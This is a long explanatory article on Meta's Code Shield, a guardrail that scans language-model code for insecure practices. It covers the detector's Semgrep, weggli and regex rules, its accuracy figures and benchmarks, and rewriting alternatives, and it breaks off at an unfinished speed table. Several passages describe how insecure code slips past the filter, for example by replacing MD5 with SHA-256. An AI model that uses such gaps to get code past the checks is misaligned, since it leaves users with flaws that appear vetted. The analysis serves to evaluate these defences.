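# Code Shield: Meta's filter for insecure code written by language models

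## What Code Shield is and the problem it addresses

Code Shield, which Meta also writes as "CodeShield", is an open-source tool that checks code written by a large language model before the code reaches the user. Meta released it on 18 April 2024 alongside its Llama 3 models. The tool scans a model's answer for known signs of insecure programming, and the application running the model can then block the answer or show it with a warning. Code Shield is a guardrail, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. It is also an inference-time filter, meaning it runs while people are using the model, after training is over.

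A developer might ask a coding assistant for a function that stores the passwords of a website's users, and the model might answer with a few lines of Python that run each password through MD5 and save the result. MD5 is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is hard to turn back. Websites store hashes so that someone who steals the database does not get the passwords. But MD5 is so fast that a thief can hash enormous numbers of guesses and see which ones match. An ordinary test would not catch this problem, because the function runs and users can log in. An application that uses Code Shield passes the model's answer to the scanner before showing it to the developer. A rule about weak hashes matches the MD5 call, and the application withholds the code.

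People do not reliably catch insecure code. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), the Meta paper that introduced the detector inside Code Shield, cites a deployment of Meta's own coding assistant in which developers accepted 22% of its suggestions. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote markedly less secure code, yet more often thought their code was safe.

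### Terms for insecure code

Code Shield uses static analysis, which examines source code for flaws without running it. It scans code with the Insecure Code Detector (ICD), Meta's library of static-analysis rules. The alternative is dynamic testing, in which someone attacks the program while it runs and observes the result. A successful attack proves that a flaw is real, but dynamic testing requires a program that runs, and chatbots often produce fragments that don't. Bhatt and colleagues built the ICD to handle incomplete code.

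However, a static tool finds only what its rules describe, so it can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SecurityEval, an early benchmark whose creators checked code from GitHub Copilot for particular weaknesses. The static analyser CodeQL found them in 18.46% of samples, while the creators found them in 73.84% when they read the same samples by hand.

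Programmers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public catalogue of software weaknesses, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the program runs them. CWE-328 is the use of a weak hash, as in the MD5 case. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake but doesn't indicate whether anyone can exploit it in a given program.

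Code Shield's Insecure Code Detector (ICD) looks for insecure coding practices, which are ways of writing code that carry a security risk whether or not an attacker can exploit it in the program at hand. For example, the C function `strcpy()` copies text into a block of memory without checking that the text fits. If the text comes from a stranger on the internet, an attacker may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the program. If the text is always the same five letters and the block is large enough to hold them, the copy is harmless. A scanner that looks for this practice may flag both programs. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, presents this as deliberate, a matter of "code hygiene" as well as of stopping attacks (*CodeShield*).

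Precision and recall measure how well such a scanner works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are insecure, and recall is the share of insecure items that get flagged. Suppose a model writes ten pieces of code, five of them insecure, and the scanner flags four, of which three are insecure and one is harmless. Precision is then three out of four, or 75%, and recall is three out of five, or 60%. When precision is low, false alarms irritate developers until they switch the tool off. Low recall is arguably worse, because insecure code gets through and appears to have passed a check.

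### From benchmark to filter

Meta began Purple Llama, its project for open safety tools and evaluations, in December 2023. The initial release contained Llama Guard, a model that detects toxic content in prompts and answers, and CyberSecEval, the first of Meta's benchmarks for the cybersecurity risks of language models. CyberSecEval tested whether models wrote insecure code or helped attackers. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, commented on 8 December that he thought neither risk was nearly as important as prompt injection, in which text from an outside source adds unauthorized instructions to a model's input.

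That release included Code Shield's detector, the ICD, but not Code Shield itself. In CyberSecEval, Bhatt and colleagues gave models coding tasks and used the ICD to count how many answers contained an insecure practice. They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families, and on average about 30% of the completions were insecure. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, the most capable coding model among them, passed only 75% of the tests.

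They also found that models with more coding ability tended to do worse on security. They guessed that a model that learns more from its training data also learns more of the insecure practices in it. That may be right, but there is some reason for doubt, because they measured ability by how closely each completion matched the text of the original human code behind the test, and that code contained the insecure practice. A model that reproduced the original faithfully would therefore score well on ability and badly on security almost by construction.

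On 18 April 2024, Meta (2024) released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Meta released Llama Guard 2, CyberSecEval 2 and Code Shield alongside them. Code Shield uses the existing Insecure Code Detector (ICD) to check a model's code before it reaches users. CyberSecEval also counts code as insecure when the ICD flags it, so a CyberSecEval score cannot reveal the flaws that Code Shield would miss.

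Meta repeated the measurement that summer on its largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3 405B, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). When the model had to continue existing code, 30.55% of its output was insecure, against 29.84% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. When it had to write code from a plain-language instruction, the figures were 38.57% and 35.24%. The open model did slightly worse than a leading closed one, but the difference was small compared with how often both wrote insecure code.

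Meta derived the prompts from real code in which the detector had already found a problem, and Wan and colleagues describe them as "likely to induce insecure code output". The results therefore don't show that a third of everyday AI code was insecure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a lower figure for ordinary files. Schreiber and Tippe studied 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories and found at least one detectable CWE weakness in 12.1% of them.

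### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

None of the models in Meta's two papers is current. The closest thing to a rerun on newer models is in *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training models to write safer code. Using CyberSecEval's instruction prompts, it judged 64.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and 67.9% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to be secure. About a third were therefore insecure, close to GPT-4 Turbo's rate a year earlier. The comparison is rough because *PurpCode* gave every model general safety instructions and scored the answers with CodeGuru, an Amazon analyser that it considered more accurate than pattern matching.

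Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest in the results, tracks how often code written by language models passes security tests. Its statement of 28 July, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, using prompts that did not ask for secure code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 ranking with 68%. Pass rates were lowest for Java, at 30%, and highest for Python, at 63%. The average in Veracode's first report was 55%, according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the company concludes that progress has stalled.

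University researchers agree that the problem persists, but "stalled" looks too strong. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found vulnerabilities in the output of all seven models it tested, and most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. Santos de Moura and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, followed seven model families through three successive releases. They had 32 models write 380,800 short programs and checked each one by running it on attack inputs. In every family the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first release did, but a gap remained between how often the code worked and how often it was also secure.

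The Bochum results also undercut Meta's early finding that more capable models write less secure code. Where a family's smaller, cheaper model differed significantly from its flagship, the smaller one was almost always less secure. Different scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. A CyberSecEval completion passes if the detector finds nothing in it, even if the code is useless, and weak models produce a lot of useless code. The Bochum team gave credit only for secure code that also worked.

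Results get much worse when the tasks are closer to real software work. *BaxBench* (2025) gave 11 models 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of a web application. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run commands. It gave them 186 feature requests from open-source projects where human programmers had once committed vulnerable code. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of one agent's solutions worked, but only 11.8% were secure.

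*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, ran a similar test on newer agents. It has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and its instructions never mention security. The best of the six agents, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was both working and secure on 24.7%, so almost two-thirds of its submissions worked but were insecure.

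Yet in the same month *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reported that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote secure code 87.1% of the time on 48 tasks, with a prompt that asked only for working code. The gap between 25% and 87% is due more to the tasks than to the models. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases, with fixes spread over many lines and files in large projects. Any such percentage, including Meta's 30%, depends as much on the tasks as on the model.

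Lack of knowledge explains surprisingly little of why models write insecure code. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) posed 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules, and none of the four models tested averaged below 86.2% on any rule catalogue. Yet one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote working code for 84.9% of a set of short tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 60.5%. Given a file system and a shell to work in, it reached 91.6%. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a more secure agent with a less secure one on tasks where both had produced working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security needs that the request didn't state.

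Asking for secure code helps some models more than others. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by 1.1 percentage points.

Coding agents also reproduce flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task securely 91.0% of the time with safe examples nearby and 42.0% with unsafe ones. Across five models, the rate fell by an average of 35.4 points. In a separate test with web applications, which included checks for weakly hashed passwords, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the rate by only 3.4 points. When asked afterwards to review the vulnerable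 C and C++ code they had written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which is a fair argument for checking code after a model writes it, whatever tool does the checking.

The value of a filter like Code Shield depends on which mistakes models still make. In Veracode's tests, models now choose sound cryptographic algorithms 87% of the time and avoid SQL injection 83% of the time, so answers that use MD5 are becoming the exception. They pass only 15% of tests for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a page that other people open, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The Bochum team also found log injection in code written by most models. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, agents wrote working code that was safe from memory errors in 34.3% of attempts, but working code that did not expose private information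 in only 0.7%. A rule can catch a weak hash by matching the call to MD5, but code that never checks who may see a customer's record may contain no suspicious line to match.

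## How Code Shield scans code and acts on the result

An application passes Code Shield the text of a model's answer and gets back a verdict, a list of findings and a recommended action. Code Shield first runs a quick check for suspicious patterns, and runs a fuller analysis only if it finds any. Otherwise, the scan ends and the application can show the answer. Meta chose this design for speed, and according to its description on PyPI, the great majority of code in production never needs the full analysis.

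The drawback is that even a good rule in the full analysis can't catch insecure code that the quick check has already let through. Meta describes the quick check in its current documentation as lightweight pattern matching and static analysis, but does not say which rules run at which stage.

One user may have run into this problem. In a GitHub post titled *Issues with testing env(input) and Pythonic SQLi*, njmennona reports that Code Shield found nothing in several SQL injection examples that came with one of its own Semgrep rules, yet Semgrep caught every example when run directly with that rule. Code Shield also passed `eval(input)`, which runs a piece of text as code, although it should flag this according to Meta's own test file. It did flag an MD5 example. Perhaps the quick check found nothing suspicious in the other examples, so the relevant rules never ran. A faulty installation could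 produce the same results, and the post doesn't establish the cause.

### What the scan returns

Meta's *Code scanner Provider impl for moderations api*, a code change to its Llama Stack toolkit for building AI applications, shows how a program uses the result. The program calls `CodeShield.scan_code()` with the text and reads three fields:

- `is_insecure` is true or false.
- `issues_found` lists the findings, each with a description and the identifier of the rule that matched.
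- `recommended_treatment` names an action. Meta's documentation describes two, which are to block the answer or to add a warning.

The result contains no estimate of how likely a finding is to be right. Llama Stack's moderation interface has a score field for each type of problem, but Meta enters 1.0 for every rule that matched.

If the scanner crashes, the moderation interface marks the answer as not flagged so that the fault doesn't block legitimate requests. It puts the error message in a separate field, so a developer who checks only the flag can't tell a clean scan from a failed one.

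### The detector's rules

The findings come from the Insecure Code Detector (ICD). In their 2023 paper, Bhatt and colleagues describe about 189 patterns for 50 CWEs. They aimed to cover the ten patterns most relevant to each programming language, and they wrote the rules in three forms.

Some are rules for Semgrep, an open-source static-analysis tool that matches the structure of code and not only its text. A minimal Semgrep rule against MD5 in Python could look like this:

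```yaml
rules:
  - id: weak-hash-md5
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: MD5 is a weak hash
    pattern: hashlib.md5(...)
```

The three dots stand for any arguments. Semgrep works out the program's structure before it looks for matches, so this rule matches a real call to the function but not a comment that mentions it. It also matches if the programmer imported the function under a different name. But the rule doesn't take into account what MD5 is used for, so it matches a program that hashes passwords and also one that finds duplicate photos, where the weakness hardly matters.

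Semgrep can also follow data through a program. In an example from the security company Trail of Bits, a rule specifies where untrusted data enters, such as a web request, and Semgrep reports a problem if that data reaches Python's `eval()`. This is closer to finding a real vulnerability, because a call to `eval()` on fixed, harmless text doesn't match. However, it works only if the scanned code includes the place where the data enters, and a short chatbot answer often doesn't.

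Other ICD rules use weggli, a tool for C and C++ only, whose queries also resemble code. It suits mistakes typical of those languages, like the unchecked `strcpy()`.

The remaining rules are regular expressions, patterns that match strings of text without using the programming language's grammar. For example, an open-source analyser listed on pkg.go.dev, the Go package index, has a rule for Android apps that includes the expression `setJavaScriptEnabled\(true\)`. The backslashes mark the parentheses as ordinary characters, so the expression matches `setJavaScriptEnabled(true)`, even inside a comment. It misses the same call if the programmer types a space before `true`. Regular expressions are fast, though, and work on any text, including code too broken for other tools to read.

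### Why the detector must handle broken code

Many static analysers expect a complete program, and some compile it first, but language models often produce only part of one. A chatbot may give a single function without its imports, or stop halfway through when it reaches its length limit. In CyberSecEval's autocomplete tests, the model receives ten lines of a file and continues from there, so its output can begin in the middle of a function. Models also make syntax errors. If the ICD skipped everything it couldn't parse, a missing bracket would let insecure code past the filter.

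The ICD looks for insecure practices rather than proven vulnerabilities partly because it scans fragments of code. Five lines containing `strcpy()`, for example, rarely show where the copied text comes from.

### Languages covered

The 2023 paper lists eight languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. Coverage is probably uneven, because the paper's Semgrep rules cover every language except Rust, and weggli handles only C and C++. Rust therefore has only regular expressions.

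Meta's 2024 documents for Code Shield give the number of supported languages as seven, without naming them, while Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* gives eight. Meta does not explain the difference. The eighth language may be Rust, since the Semgrep rules cover exactly seven languages, but this is a guess. More importantly for users, none of these counts includes Go or Ruby, so a clean result for code in either language is little evidence that the code is secure.

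The documented list of weaknesses has barely changed, and Meta now describes coverage as more than 50 CWEs. Its current description mentions Semgrep and regular expressions but not weggli, although a comment in Meta's tests for Llama Stack lists weggli among the tools Code Shield uses. The Python package repository piwheels lists only two releases of the Code Shield package, on 18 and 19 April 2024. Libraries change constantly, and nobody writing a rule in 2024 could have named a risky function that a library added in 2026. Organisations can add their own rules, which helps if they have someone to write and maintain them.

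### A worked example

Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* uses LlamaFirewall, Meta's 2025 guardrail framework for AI agents, to run the scanner on two messages from an assistant. LlamaFirewall returns a decision, a reason and a score.

The first message contains a function that calculates a damped sine wave, which gradually dies away. The function does only arithmetic, so no rule matches, the score is 0 and the decision is to allow the message.

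The other message contains a function called `store_password`, which hashes a password with MD5. The score is 1, the decision is to block, and the reason lists three findings:

| Finding | CWE | Line | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hashing algorithm | CWE-327 | 7 | Warning |
| Broken or risky cryptographic algorithm | CWE-327 | 7 | Warning |
| MD5 considered insecure | CWE-328 | 7 | Warning |

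All three findings concern the same call to `hashlib.md5`. The catalogue's entries overlap, with CWE-327 covering broken or risky cryptography in general and CWE-328 covering weak hashes, and so do the detector's rules. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of the number of problems, and a team that tracked findings per answer would count this function three times.

Code Shield reports the MD5 call on line 7, but the call is on line 5 of the code itself. It is on line 7 only if you also count the English sentence that introduces the code and the marker that opens the code block. So the scanner evidently worked on the whole message, which is not valid Python. The function also has a syntax error, an extra closing parenthesis on the line after the MD5 call. Code Shield flags the function even though Python could not run it.

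Each finding has the severity "warning", but LlamaFirewall still blocks the message because severity doesn't determine which action it takes. A company that wants to block serious problems and only warn about minor ones would have to set up that policy itself.

A developer could also respond to this result with a change that removes the findings but not the danger. If they replace MD5 with SHA-256, a newer hash function with no comparable weakness, a rule that matches calls to MD5 no longer applies. But SHA-256 is also very fast, and the three findings don't include the fact that passwords need a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt.

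### Blocking, warning and letting code through

Blocking is the safest response to insecure code, but it is also the most annoying one when the scanner is wrong. How annoying it is depends partly on what the user is told. In one of Meta's tests for Llama Stack, the scanner blocks a message containing MD5 code and the user sees "Sorry, I found security concerns in the code." The identifiers of the matching rules go into the metadata, which most users will never see. Llama Stack's newer moderation interface is more helpful because its message describes each problem and includes the recommended treatment.

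A warning lets the developer decide whether to use the code, which suits a tool that also flags harmless uses of a risky practice. But developers who see many warnings may stop reading them.

An application can also let the code through and just record the finding. Meta suggests moving code into production faster when the scan finds nothing. That seems the least wise of these options, because a clean scan does not replace a security review.

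The right response also depends on the product. A coding assistant built into an editor scans each suggestion before showing it, so it can drop an insecure one and the developer may never notice. In a chatbot, the user has asked for the code and is waiting for it, so a refusal is much more noticeable and a warning will often be the better choice. The application also has to hold back the code until the scan finishes, which is awkward for a chatbot that shows its answer word by word.

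Code from agents is harder to check, because an agent can write a file and run it before anyone has read it. In Meta's documentation, the scan therefore comes before code is committed to a project or executed. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's command-line coding agent, instead proposes running Code Shield after the agent has edited a file or executed a command, and adding any warning to the conversation so that the model can correct its work. The post's sample code doesn't match the calls in Meta's documentation, so it is best read as a sketch. Scanning afterwards is reasonable for file edits, since an insecure file does no harm until someone runs it, but a check meant to stop a dangerous command has to happen before the command runs. Codex CLI can also call a scanner before each action and refuse the action.

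Dangerous commands raise another problem because malicious code isn't necessarily insecure. In its overview of Purple Llama, Meta lists "code interpreter abuse prevention" among Code Shield's purposes. A code interpreter is a service that runs the model's code for the user, and someone might abuse it by asking for a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. Such a program need not contain a weak hash or an unchecked memory copy. Meta's tests for Llama Stack use Llama Guard to catch that request.

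### Rewriting the code instead

A filter can't replace the bad code it withholds. The alternative is to have a model revise the answer before the user sees it. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024) describes a framework that combines parts of both approaches. The framework checks a model's code with Semgrep and weggli, two of the engines behind the ICD, and has a component that can reformulate the prompt sent to the model.

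Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) took rewriting further in *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*. Their system, SOSecure, uses advice from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They collected answers and comments that mention security, and kept those where the answer or a comment had at least one upvote. When a model writes code, SOSecure retrieves the five answers with the most similar code, along with their comments. SOSecure gives these to the model, which either revises its code or leaves it unchanged.

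The search finds discussions by matching words, which suits the task because many security warnings concern one specific function or setting. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a web application that ran commands with the setting `shell=True`, which can let an attacker add their own commands. SOSecure found a discussion warning against that setting, and the model rewrote the code without it.

A rewrite can also fix a problem that the advice doesn't directly address. In another case, a web application stored user data with Python's `pickle` module, which can run an attacker's code when it loads the data. The retrieved discussion warned against running code dynamically in web applications, though not against `pickle` itself. The model switched to JSON, a format that holds only data. GPT-4 had not made this change when asked to revise the same code without the discussion.

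The largest test used 240 pieces of Python from real conversations with chatbots, all of which two static analysers had flagged. The measure was the share of flagged problems that the analysers no longer reported after revision:

| What GPT-4 received | Problems no longer reported |
|---|---|
| A request to revise its code for security | 41.2% |
| The CWE label of the weakness | 45.8% |
| Stack Overflow discussions | 96.7% |

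The obvious way to combine Code Shield with rewriting is to send its finding back to the model and ask for a new version. In the experiment, GPT-4 fixed fewer than half the problems when given only the CWE label. A Code Shield finding contains somewhat more than the label, including a line number and a short description, and newer models than GPT-4 may need less help. Still, the experiment suggests that explaining why the code is dangerous helps much more than naming the weakness.

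The 96.7% may overstate how well the fixes worked. A problem counted as fixed when the analysers stopped reporting it, which can happen while a danger remains, as the swap from MD5 to SHA-256 shows. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn also did not systematically test whether the revised programs still worked, though they inspected ten from each dataset by hand and found none broken. Some of the Stack Overflow advice was out of date, and in a few cases it led the model to keep old versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

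The gain was smaller in C, where SOSecure fixed 73.3% of problems, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4 without the discussions. The test set had 40 programs, but these percentages are consistent with only 15 flagged problems, of which SOSecure fixed 11 and GPT-4 alone fixed 8. A difference of three problems is weak evidence that the method works in other languages.

Rewriting also costs more than filtering. SOSecure calls the model a second time for every answer, including the many that were already fine, while Code Shield needs no model and never alters the code. An application could save money by rewriting only the answers that Code Shield flags and then scanning the new versions, but it would not rewrite any insecure code that the scanner missed the first time.

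## How accurate and how fast Code Shield is

Meta's accuracy figures for Code Shield come from one test of its Insecure Code Detector (ICD). Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model completions per programming language by hand as secure or insecure, then compared the labels with the detector's results. The ICD had a precision of 96%, so nearly everything it flagged was insecure, and a recall of 79%, so it missed about one insecure completion in five.

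They published this in December 2023, four months before Code Shield came out. In July 2024 Wan and colleagues gave the same two numbers, with the same description of the test, as evidence for Code Shield. But Code Shield runs a quick check before the full analysis, so its own recall is below 79% unless the quick check catches everything the full analysis would.

The sample was also small. Bhatt and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each language as well as overall, but 50 completions are too few to give reliable figures for a single language. If 15 of the 50 are insecure, one more miss lowers the recall for that language by almost 7 percentage points.

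The labels are another source of uncertainty, because experts often disagree about whether code is secure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had two software engineers label the same 50 AI-written Python programs. The engineers agreed on 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure, and the other 17. In describing its test, Meta doesn't say how many people labelled each completion or whether they already knew the ICD's result. A stricter labeller would probably have found more insecure code that the ICD missed.

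Wan and colleagues also write that Code Shield identifies its patterns with "an accuracy of 90%", but they don't explain how they measured this. Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are right, and it depends on how much of the code is insecure. With 96% precision and 79% recall, accuracy would be 90% if about 41% of the completions were insecure. The 90% figure could therefore come from the same test as the precision and recall figures, but this is a guess.

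### What the figures would mean in use

Suppose a model writes 1,000 completions and 300 of them are insecure, which is close to the average rate in Meta's first benchmark. Based on Meta's figures for precision and recall, the scanner catches 237 of the 300. It also flags about 10 of the 700 safe completions, a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. About 753 completions pass, and the 63 insecure ones it missed make up 8% of them.

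Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 completions are insecure and the recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The scanner catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 14 of the 980 safe ones, so its precision falls to about 53%.

| Illustration, per 1,000 completions | 300 insecure | 20 insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged | 237 | 16 |
| Insecure and missed | 63 | 4 |
| Safe but flagged | 10 | 14 |
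| Precision | 96% | 53% |
| Insecure share of what passes | 8% | 0.4% |

Both columns are illustrations, not measurements, but the second is probably closer to ordinary use. According to Meta's package page on PyPI, the quick check classifies over 98% of production traffic as benign, so Code Shield can flag at most 2% of it. The 53% may be too pessimistic, though, because the safe completions in Meta's test answered tasks that invite a risky practice. Everyday code unrelated to such practices should cause fewer false alarms.

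Meta has released one figure from real use. On 18 April 2024, Meta (2024) announced that Code Shield had prevented "tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions" by its internal coding model that year. It did not say how many suggestions the model made, so the share that Code Shield blocked can't be calculated. Meta also didn't say how many of the blocked suggestions were false alarms, or how many developers would have accepted. The figure is evidence that Meta used the tool on a large scale, but not that the tool is accurate.

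### How CyberSecEval builds its tests

The completions that Bhatt and colleagues labelled were answers to CyberSecEval's coding prompts, which they had chosen partly by using the ICD. To make the benchmark, they ran the ICD over a large collection of open-source code and turned each line it flagged into a task in one of two ways.

In an autocomplete test, the model under test received the ten lines before the flagged one and had to continue the code. If the flagged line called `strcpy()`, the model might write the same call or choose something safer. In an instruction test, a language model first turned the flagged line and the code around it into a plain English request, such as one for C code to parse a CSV file. The model under test saw only that request.

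The ICD then scored the answers. Code Shield uses the same detector, so CyberSecEval cannot measure how much Code Shield improves security, though Meta does not say this. A model behind Code Shield would get a nearly perfect score even if the code that got through was full of flaws the detector misses. Wan and colleagues write that Code Shield can significantly mitigate insecure suggestions, but they support this with the detector's precision and recall. They did not compare models with and without Code Shield, as they did for Llama Guard, which cut the rate at which Llama 3 405B complied with requests to help with cyberattacks by 50.4%.

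Lunghi and colleagues show that scoring code with the same tool that guided the model can be misleading. They tested several ways of using a static analyser's alerts to guide a model towards safer code. On one benchmark, these methods significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts in all 12 comparisons. When they used a separate AI judge, which they had checked against human labels, the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12.

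Meta's choice of prompts also limits how far the 79% recall generalizes. Each prompt came from code containing a weakness that the ICD has a rule for, so it is fairly safe to infer that the insecure answers contained mostly weaknesses of that kind. Other weaknesses, such as a web application's failure to check who is logged in, would rarely appear in such a sample. The 79% therefore estimates how often the ICD catches the kinds of weaknesses it has rules for, and its recall across all insecure code could be far lower.

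### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers got worse results. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the ICD on 800 samples from CyberNative, a dataset that pairs a secure and an insecure answer to each coding question. The detector caught 278 of the 400 insecure samples, for a recall of 69.5%. But it also flagged 191 of the 400 secure ones, so its precision was only 59.3%, compared with 50% for flagging code at random.

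CodeQL did even worse, with a precision of 50.3% and a recall of 37.5%. The researchers also hand-labelled another 142 Python samples written by a model. The ICD classified 60.6% of them correctly, and CodeQL 43.0%.

The CyberNative result may be too harsh on the ICD. A secure answer that keeps a risky function and adds a check may still match one of the ICD's rules. The dataset's labels may also be unreliable. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same samples, it flagged 305 of the 400 labelled secure, more than the ICD did. Still, labelling errors would have to be extremely common to explain the whole gap between the 48% of secure samples that the ICD flagged here and the 1.4% false-alarm rate in the illustration based on Meta's figures.

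In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested Code Shield itself, not just its detector. They work at the bank Capital One and were presenting a rival tool that runs AI-written Python under restrictions. They used 164 safe programs from HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python tasks, and 470 unsafe versions in which a language model had inserted a problem. Code Shield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

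The 68% detection rate is better than it looks, because about 43% of the inserted problems were not typical insecure coding practices but faults such as infinite loops, deadlocks and runaway memory use. Code Shield also blocked 7% of the safe programs, which is more worrying. If only 20 of 1,000 completions were insecure, these rates would produce about 14 correct alerts and 69 false ones, a precision of about 17%.

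Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, ran Code Shield on C and C++ alongside CodeQL and Snyk Code, a commercial analyser. They wrote 84 prompts based on known weaknesses and gave them to ten models, most of them small and all of them now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered every prompt twice, once as a plain assistant and once with a system prompt that told it to write secure code. They then counted the different CWEs that each tool reported:

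| Tool | Plain assistant | Told to write secure code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37 | 29 |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 12 |
| Code Shield | 3 | 2 |

Code Shield also flagged fewer files than CodeQL, between 0% and 11% depending on the model and prompt, compared with 5% to 35% for CodeQL. According to Shahid and colleagues, Code Shield has only 23 rules for C and C++. All its findings fell under three CWEs, which cover unsafe memory handling and the use of inherently dangerous functions.

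These results don't measure recall, because Shahid and colleagues did not establish which findings were correct. They also say they did not intend a direct comparison of the tools. The count of CWEs overstates what CodeQL found, because CodeQL can report one problem under several CWE numbers. For example, four CWEs about file paths have identical counts for every model, so they are almost certainly the same findings. Many of CodeQL's other findings were unchecked return values, which often affect reliability more than security. But CodeQL may have missed problems too, because it could analyse only files that compiled, and some didn't.

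Code Shield also seems to count problems more than once. Every count of its findings in the study is even, which suggests that it reported each problem twice. In Meta's tutorial, it reported a single MD5 call three times.

The gap is large even after these allowances. Code Shield checks C code for only a few well-known mistakes, so a C programmer who relies on it should also run a broader analyser before releasing anything.

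The GitHub post by njmennona also describes a recall failure: Code Shield missed SQL injection examples that Semgrep caught with Code Shield's own rule. A test of the rules alone would not have revealed this failure. The post is issue 91 in Meta's Purple Llama repository, and in November 2025 it still had no reply, assignee or linked fix.

### Static analysers compared with tests and attacks

The best way to check a static analyser's results is to run the code and attack it. No study has done this for Code Shield, but Lunghi and colleagues did it for Semgrep, one of the engines behind the ICD, and Bandit, an analyser for Python. They had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks and assessed only the programs that worked. They counted a SecEvalPlus program as insecure if it failed a security test, and a BaxBench program as insecure if an attack on the running application succeeded.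 The third benchmark, RiskyPy, has no such tests, so they used an AI judge.

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 75.0–83.3% | 4.2–5.6% |
| *BaxBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash only | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 47.6–61.2% | 80.0–93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs. Many of its tasks involve weaknesses with no telltale line of code for a rule to match. The analysers' precision was high, but so was the share of all working programs that were insecure. For two of the three models, a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than any other working program.

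The same was true of DeepSeek's programs on *BaxBench*. The most frequent alert was for servers that accept connections from any network address. The task required this, so a filter that blocked code on that alert would have blocked programs for meeting the requirement.

RiskyPy is the most useful comparison for Meta's test. It includes only tasks for which Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a model's solution, much as Meta built its prompts from code that the ICD had flagged. Recall was 80% or more on RiskyPy, close to the 79% in Meta's test, but around 5% on SecEvalPlus. This is good evidence that choosing tasks with an analyser makes the analyser's recall look much higher than it would be on other code.

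The numbers themselves don't apply to Code Shield, because Lunghi and colleagues used a public set of 225 Semgrep rules and tested only Python, while the ICD has its own rules and covers other languages.

Other studies have compared analysers with human reviewers. The result most favourable to analysers comes from *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), in which researchers inspected 40 generated programs by hand and disagreed with CodeQL on only three, one false alarm and two misses. But a good result was to be expected, because 12 of the 41 CodeQL rules they used had been written for the scenarios in the benchmarks. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on a much larger set, 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, and warns against relying on static analysis alone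 to judge whether code is secure.

### Speed

Meta has published three sets of speed figures, all from its own production systems:

| Source | Settled by the quick check | Typical time | Time when the full analysis runs |
|---|---|---|---|
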